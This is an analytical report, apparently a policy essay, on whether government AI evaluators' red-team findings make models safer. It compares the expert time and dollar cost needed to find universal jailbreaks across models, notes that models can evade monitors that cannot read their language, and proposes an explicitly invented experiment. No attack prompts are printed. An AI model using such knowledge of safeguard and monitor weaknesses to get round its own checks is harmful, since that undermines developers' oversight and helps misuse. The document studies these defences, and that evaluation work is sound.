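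GovAI compares embedded assessments to arrangements in other industries. At least two resident inspectors work at every American nuclear power plant, and bank supervisors are continuously present at the largest banks. But these inspectors and supervisors work for government agencies with legal powers, so the comparison supports putting public officials inside AI companies more than it supports relying on METR or Redwood. Putting officials there would also face political difficulties, since an administration that did not want AISI to have a new model would be unlikely to welcome British officials inside the company that built it.

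Private and public evaluators could still work together. GovAI proposes, as a later step, that the most serious unresolved concerns go to a government body in a largely unredacted report. The assessors would supply the access that AISI and CAISI often lack, and officials might be able to investigate or require a fix. GovAI accepts that such a rule could make developers less willing to take part while assessments remain voluntary. The rule would also need a government body able to act on the report. In September, six technology companies promised in a voluntary accord with the White House to work with independent auditors, but the administration has not said how it will check that they do.

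## Evidence that the feedback makes systems safer

The strongest evidence that feedback makes AI systems safer would be a causal study comparing systems whose developers received a government evaluator's findings with similar systems whose developers did not. Nobody seems to have published one for AI. The next best evidence is measurement over time, and AISI has measured a large rise in the effort it takes to defeat some safeguards. Confirmed fixes of single flaws are weaker evidence, and the weakest is the opinions of the evaluators and developers, who would all like the work to look useful.

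This order applies to the question of whether whole systems are safer. A confirmed fix is close to conclusive evidence on the narrower question of whether a government report ever leads to a repair.

### Single fixes and the parties' own judgements

OpenAI fixed the flaws in ChatGPT Agent within one business day of CAISI's report, so the report very likely prompted the repair. But someone else might have found the same flaws a few weeks later, in which case CAISI's work made the system safer only for those weeks. Outsiders also can't tell from a fix how many similar weaknesses remain. Closing one serious hole helps a lot if the system has five, but barely hinders attackers if it has five hundred. AISI expected to find more jailbreaks like the ones it had reported in GPT-5.6.

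The word "confirmed" also slightly overstates the evidence, because usually the developer announces the fix and the evaluator publishes no result of its own. AISI published a result for GPT-5.5 but had been unable to verify the final safeguards. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* describes the episode as more proof that jailbreaks remain a serious weakness even in the most capable models.

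The people involved are more positive. Xander Davies of AISI's red team told The New York Times that companies "actually strengthen their system with us". The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* announced that "huge strides are being made" on safeguards and mentioned AISI's work with companies alongside this, but the government funds AISI and so has a reason to present its work favourably.

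Insiders' statements are more informative when they are unflattering to the insiders themselves. In the conference talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies said that defenders were "a long way from cracking it" if determined attackers kept trying. OpenAI and Anthropic have also kept spending engineers' time on AISI's findings, which probably means they find them useful, although both companies have other reasons to stay on good terms with governments.

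### Ten minutes against seven hours

UK AISI's main measurement compares two leading AI systems released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. In each case, an expert red-teamer looked for a universal jailbreak that would get the system to answer prohibited questions about biological misuse. UK AISI reports that finding one took 10 minutes for the older system and more than 7 hours for the newer one, about 40 times as much expert effort. The two jailbreaks worked about equally well.

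AISI counts an attack as a strong universal jailbreak only if it extracts prohibited information nearly as accurate as a similar model would give without safeguards. This excludes attacks that get past the filters but degrade the model's answers too much to be useful. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer than 7 hours to develop a comparable attack.

However, the 10 minutes and the 7 hours measure different activities. For the older system, the tester found and used a publicly known attack, which had presumably taken somebody more than 10 minutes to discover. For the newer one, AISI had to invent a new jailbreak. If that jailbreak leaked, the next person could use it against the newer system in minutes, until the developer blocked it.

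The comparison is still meaningful, because closing off the public attacks is a real gain. On the day of each test, someone could misuse the older system after a short search, while misusing the newer one required expertise and a working day. But the figure of 40 probably overestimates how much harder it had become to discover an attack from scratch.

### The difference depends on the company and the topic

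AISI found similarly large differences between systems of about the same age. Davies said in his talk that his team took about 30 minutes to jailbreak some companies' latest models and about 5 hours to jailbreak others. He also said that, within a single model, a universal jailbreak took about 5 hours for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful topics.

The gap between topics exists partly because companies have built some of their monitors specifically to catch biological misuse, and those monitors do nothing about other requests. UK AISI adds that a topic is easier to defend if it has few harmless uses, because the developer can block more of it without annoying customers. Coverage can also be patchy within a single topic, and some systems answered certain malicious requests without a jailbreak.

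How people can access a model also affects how well its safeguards hold. Safeguards on open-weight models took about as little time to break as those on the worst-defended closed models. AISI also warns that letting customers fine-tune a closed model, or use it without some of the usual filters, can create weaknesses that are hard to fix.

The size of the increase therefore depends heavily on which systems and topic AISI chose. If AISI had compared the older system with one of the less well-defended new ones, the increase would have been from 10 minutes to about 30. If it had chosen a topic other than biology, there might have been no increase. AISI itself notes that progress can look rapid or very muted depending on what one measures. The 40-fold figure is what one company achieved on the topic it had worked on hardest, not an average for the industry.

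An independent comparison from July 2026 found the same unevenness. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes how FAR.AI, the nonprofit that had earlier tested ChatGPT Agent for OpenAI, ran the same attacks on four models and estimated what an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak with its tools. FAR.AI counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, such as chemistry or hacking. The estimate was $58 to break xAI's Grok 4.5 in every domain, or $24 for hacking alone, and less than $300 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000.

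This ranking is consistent with government feedback helping, because Anthropic and OpenAI, whose models did best, have also published the most about working with AISI and CAISI. But companies that invite outsiders to attack their products probably also spend more on their own defences, which could also explain the ranking. Google has a partnership with AISI too, yet Gemini was still easy to break. FAR.AI attributes the strongest safeguards to more than a year of steady investment in several layers of defence, but does not try to establish where the ideas for those layers came from.

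### Did the models simply become more intelligent?

The 40-fold increase may have a cause other than feedback. Davies recalls that when he entered the field, some people expected jailbreaks to disappear as models got better at understanding what users were trying to do. If that were happening, the newer system might have been harder to attack just because it was six months more advanced.

AISI checked this with data from a public competition that it ran with the company Gray Swan AI, in which people attacked many models. It compared each model's resistance to attack with its score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions. Differences in GPQA scores accounted for only about 10 per cent of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). More capable models did tend to be a bit more robust, but Davies points out that the improvement was much smaller than the one between AISI's two systems.

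Making a model more capable can help an attacker. UK AISI gives the example of a model that can converse in a language or code that its monitor cannot interpret. If the developer upgrades the model but not the monitor, the whole system may become easier to attack.

The result makes greater intelligence an unlikely explanation for most of the 40-fold increase, but does not rule it out. Davies himself calls GPQA a flawed measure of capability, and the competition tested a range of malicious requests, not only biological ones. A comparison across companies could also hide an effect of capability within one company's models, if the companies with the most capable models happened to put less work into safeguards. Still, AISI seems right to conclude that robustness depends mostly on the effort companies put into it. This is encouraging because companies can decide to put in more effort, and government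 feedback is one of several things that might direct that effort.

### Results from 2026

The most useful later figures are about hacking, where safeguards had been less developed. The six-hour jailbreak that The New York Times reported in May 2026 was probably the one AISI found for GPT-5.5, because the time and topic match.

Six hours is a big improvement on the 10 minutes Davies gave for topics outside biology if those topics included hacking, but he does not say whether they did. The GPT-5.5 jailbreak also worked on long agent tasks, and if AISI did not require this in 2025, the two times are not comparable.

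GPT-5.6 shows no clear improvement, since AISI often needed only hours to jailbreak it too. OpenAI had given the larger GPT-5.6 models a new safeguard that, like Anthropic's probe, monitors the model's internal calculations. If AISI still needed only hours to jailbreak those models, either the safeguard made little difference to expert attackers or the attackers had improved about as fast as the defences. A time given only as "hours" is too imprecise to show which explanation is right.

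OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5 per cent of requests in the company's own set of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share that the model fails to refuse fell from 41 to 8.5 per cent, or by nearly four-fifths. OpenAI does not say how much of this improvement came from government findings. The figures cover only refusals by the model itself, without any separate classifier. They also come from a fixed set of jailbreaks, and AISI's team would try others.

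Anthropic has made the most impressive claim, that outside testers including AISI found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 before its release. AISI's own account of that testing, if published with the hours its experts spent, would be better evidence of progress than the comparison of two unnamed systems. Until then, there is reason for caution, because whether anyone finds a jailbreak depends as much on the testers as on the system. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol with tools that combine known techniques, while AISI's specialists, who could see the classifiers' decisions and the monitor's reasoning, found one in every round.

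### Why the trend does not isolate the effect of feedback

Even if safeguards against biological misuse improved greatly between AISI's two tests, that would not show that AISI caused the improvement.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) published a single time measurement for each of two systems, without naming them or saying whether the same company made both. The time can vary tenfold between companies, so part of the increase may be a pre-existing difference between companies. AISI had also tested more than 30 systems by then. Its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* says the institute had previously shared its results mostly within government and with AI companies, so outsiders cannot check how typical these two systems were.

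Companies were changing many things at once. UK AISI credits the improvement to safety training, monitoring, and greater effort to find and quickly fix universal jailbreaks. The training includes OpenAI's "deliberative alignment", which teaches a model to reason about written safety rules before it answers, and the monitoring includes Anthropic's constitutional classifiers. Government testers helped with the jailbreak work and attacked early versions of the classifiers. But the companies would surely have built classifiers anyway, and they also employ other testers.

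These contributions are difficult to separate in the case of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Four private red-teaming organisations began testing on 3 June 2026 and continued for more than a month. OpenAI ran its own automated search for jailbreaks during the same release cycle, while AISI reported its findings in several rounds. OpenAI used all three sources to improve the same safeguards, and it has published nothing that would show how much each contributed to any improvement.

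Davies says his team has also responded to every advance in defence with more sophisticated attacks. Better attackers need less time, so the measured improvement understates the true improvement in the safeguards. Deeper access has the same effect. The public attack on the older system has the opposite effect, because it made the starting time unusually short. There is no good way to tell from two numbers which error is larger.

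Finally, expert time is only loosely related to harm. Davies calls it "a pretty rough metric" and says AISI is working on better ones. AISI cautions that a model may comply with a harmful request but give an answer that is wrong or that a novice could not use. FAR.AI argues that an attacker refused by one model will probably try several others, so the security of the whole field depends heavily on the weakest model within reach. If that is right, making GPT-5.6 harder to misuse will mainly prevent harms that need GPT-5.6's level of ability, because an attacker could use a weaker model for anything it does equally well.

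### An invented experiment

An evaluator could at least find out how much of a trend comes from better safeguards and how much from changes in the attackers. The following experiment and its figures are invented.

A year ago, an evaluator attacked a developer's safeguards and kept a copy of the attack tools and instructions it used. The developer kept a copy of the safeguards. Both have since produced new versions. The evaluator now recruits 40 testers of similar skill who have never seen any of this material, and randomly assigns ten to each combination of old or new safeguards and old or new attack methods. The table gives each group's median time to find a universal jailbreak.

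| | Old attack methods | New attack methods |
|---|---|---|
| Old safeguards | 1 hour | 30 minutes |
| New safeguards | 20 hours | 4 hours |

Without the experiment, the evaluator would know only that an attack took 1 hour last year and takes 4 hours now. It would report that the system had become four times as hard to break.

The table shows that the safeguards have improved by more than that. Against the new attack methods, the ones that matter today, the old safeguards last 30 minutes and the new ones last 4 hours, an eightfold increase. The simple comparison over time showed only half of this improvement because attackers had meanwhile halved the time they needed to break the old safeguards.

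The new safeguards do even better against the old methods, raising the time from 1 hour to 20. The difference between 20 and 8 suggests that the developer had partly trained its safeguards to recognise attacks it already knew. Testing only with the old methods would have greatly overstated the improvement. This is a reason for caution about results like Astra's 91.5 per cent, which come from a developer's existing collection of jailbreaks.

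The trend can also hide an improvement completely. If the new methods had broken the new safeguards in 1 hour instead of 4, the evaluator would have measured 1 hour in both years and might have concluded that the developer had achieved nothing, even though the new safeguards would still have doubled the time an up-to-date attacker needed. Something like this may have happened between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, but AISI has not published the figures needed to confirm it.

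Running such an experiment would be awkward but possible. Experienced testers cannot forget what they have learned, which is why the evaluator in the example uses newcomers and a preserved set of tools. Developers can easily put an old classifier back, but refusal training is part of the model itself, so testing the old safeguards may partly mean testing an old model. Some testers would also run out of time without finding anything. The evaluator would have to record their times as, for example, "more than 40 hours", because leaving them out would make the best safeguards look worse than they are.

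### How to estimate the evaluator's share

The experiment would show that the safeguards had improved, but not whether the evaluator's reports led to the improvement. To find out, the developer would need to test a third version, with all the new safeguards except the changes it made in response to those reports. OpenAI probably has the records to attempt this, since AISI delivered its findings as written reports.

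Suppose another group of testers, using the new methods, breaks this third version in 2.5 hours. The developer's other work has then raised the time from 30 minutes to 2.5 hours, a factor of 5, and the evaluator's findings have raised it from 2.5 hours to 4, a factor of 1.6. Together they make up the eightfold improvement. But the time it takes to find a jailbreak varies so much that, with only ten testers in each group, a difference between 2.5 and 4 hours could easily be due to chance. A serious study would need many more testers, or automated attackers that can repeat the search hundreds of times.

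Even the factor of 1.6 would be too high if other people would have found the same weaknesses. The developer could check this by asking its internal team, its private testers and the government evaluator to submit their findings before seeing each other's. If AISI reported 12 weaknesses and 9 of them also appeared on another list, only 3 would have depended on AISI, though those 3 might be the most serious. This comparison would take little effort, and it seems odd that no developer has published one, even with the descriptions of the weaknesses removed.

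A randomised trial would be more convincing. Nobody should withhold a dangerous finding for a trial, but AISI cannot test every product at once, so it could choose at random which ones to test first. Independent testers could later attack both the products AISI had tested and those still waiting. The two big problems are that the trial would be small, because a handful of companies build nearly all frontier models, and that a company would apply what it learned from AISI about one product to the rest. For example, the three GPT-5.6 models share most of their safeguards, so testing only one would show almost no difference even if the test had been very useful.

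### What governments add, and at what price

Developers can also find weaknesses by using their own staff, hiring contractors, or offering bounties, which are payments to anyone who reports a flaw. How much a government evaluator adds therefore depends on what it finds or does that these methods would not.

The testing of GPT-5.6 is the best public evidence that AISI's red team finds things other testers miss. The private testers had over a month and much the same access, but AISI still found universal jailbreaks in every round. The main difference in access that OpenAI describes is that AISI also had the exact wording of OpenAI's policies, which can explain only a little of AISI's success. The natural explanation is that AISI's testers are very good. However, OpenAI does not say whether the private organisations found similar jailbreaks, or how much of their work was complete when AISI began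 each round.

OpenAI's automated search can try far more attacks than any human team, and the company can rerun it after every change. But AISI's results suggest that the search misses some kinds of attacks.

Bounties bring in large numbers of people with unusual ideas, and the company pays only for results. AISI used a public competition to collect the attacks for its comparison of capability and robustness. Bounties suit weaknesses that an ordinary customer could find, but are less suitable for work that requires a helpful-only model or a list of prohibited biology questions, because a company would be reckless to give either to strangers.

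Contractors can receive that kind of material, but they depend on the company for their income and usually report to it alone. This doesn't always stop them from criticising it. FAR.AI, a nonprofit, criticised the design of ChatGPT Agent after testing it for OpenAI. It has since told the public more than the government has about which companies have weak safeguards. FAR.AI published a ranking that names them, while AISI left the companies' names out of its jailbreak comparison and says its trends report is not meant to compare developers.

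Governments have some advantages that are hard to copy. According to The New York Times, AISI works with Britain's security services to identify and prepare for new threats. Its testers may therefore know more than a contractor about what real attackers want from a model. They can also warn the people responsible for power stations or hospitals about a new ability without waiting for the developer to do it. Measurements of jailbreak times would not capture these benefits, which may be more valuable than the repairs. AISI similarly says its results show why Britain needs this capacity inside the government.

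The cost is harder to judge, because AISI does much besides attacking developers' safeguards and it is unclear how much of its annual budget of about £66 million goes to that work. If the work takes a tenth of the budget and produces 50 serious findings a year, both of which are guesses, each finding costs about £130,000, or about £260,000 if other testers would have caught half of them anyway. That seems expensive for a jailbreak that extracts mildly improper advice, but very cheap for one that would have given real help to someone building a biological weapon. The programme's value therefore depends mostly on a few of its most serious findings, which are the ones governments are least likely to publish.

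Government testing also takes up developers' time, because their engineers have to prepare special access, reproduce each attack and answer questions. The testing itself carries some risk, as AISI's incident of July 2026 showed. These burdens seem modest compared with the damage a seriously misused model could do. The more relevant comparison is with what the same money and time would achieve if spent on more private testing, but nobody has published the figures for that.

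### Causal evidence from workplaces and hospitals

Other fields have studies of randomly assigned inspections, which AI lacks. California chose some workplaces for safety inspections at random, and *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. Because the selection was random, the inspections are the most likely cause of any later difference between the two groups.

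Levine (2012) told a committee of the US House of Representatives that inspected workplaces had 9 per cent fewer injuries and 26 per cent lower workers' compensation costs. The researchers detected no harm to employment, wages, sales or credit ratings. This is good evidence that a government inspection can make a workplace safer at little cost to the business.

The inspectors had legal powers, however. In *The evidence is in*, Brad Hammock, a lawyer who represents employers, was unimpressed by the result because reducing injuries is the whole point of enforcement. AISI and CAISI cannot fine anyone, so studies of feedback without enforcement would be a closer match. Medicine has hundreds of them.

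In health care, "audit and feedback" means measuring how well doctors or other staff follow good practice and then showing them the results. *Audit and feedback* (Ivers, Yogasingam and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 292 randomised studies of this method for Cochrane, an organisation that summarises medical evidence. The median improvement was 2.7 percentage points. When larger studies were given more weight, the average was 6.2 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 4.1 to 8.2. An improvement of 6.2 points would raise the share of patients getting a recommended treatment from 60 per cent to about 66 per cent.

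The effects varied widely, and a quarter of the measured outcomes showed no improvement or got worse. Feedback tended to work better when initial performance was poor, when it concerned an individual rather than a team, and when it compared that person with the best performers. It also helped if a respected colleague was involved and if people could discuss the results and received a specific plan for improvement. Much of this resembles the advice for making AI findings useful, which is to name the component at fault and get the finding to engineers who already know the testers. Evaluators less often compare developers with their best competitor, and AISI's results might have more effect if it did so, at least in private.

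Contrary to what the reviewers expected, repeated feedback was associated with smaller effects, which is awkward for evaluators who value constant contact. The reason may be that people used repeated feedback for more stubborn problems. Most of the findings about what makes feedback work come from comparing different studies, so they are weaker than the evidence that feedback works at all. The reviewers had moderate confidence in the average effect, and judged 39 per cent of the studies to be at high risk of bias.

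Neither 9 per cent nor 6 points is a sensible forecast for AI. A developer can fix a classifier once and protect every customer, while a hospital has to change the habits of each doctor, so feedback to a developer might have a much larger effect. But people who want to misuse a model look for ways around its safeguards, whereas patients don't try to get around better prescribing. A safeguard that has just passed its test may therefore be much weaker a few months later, even if nobody has changed it.
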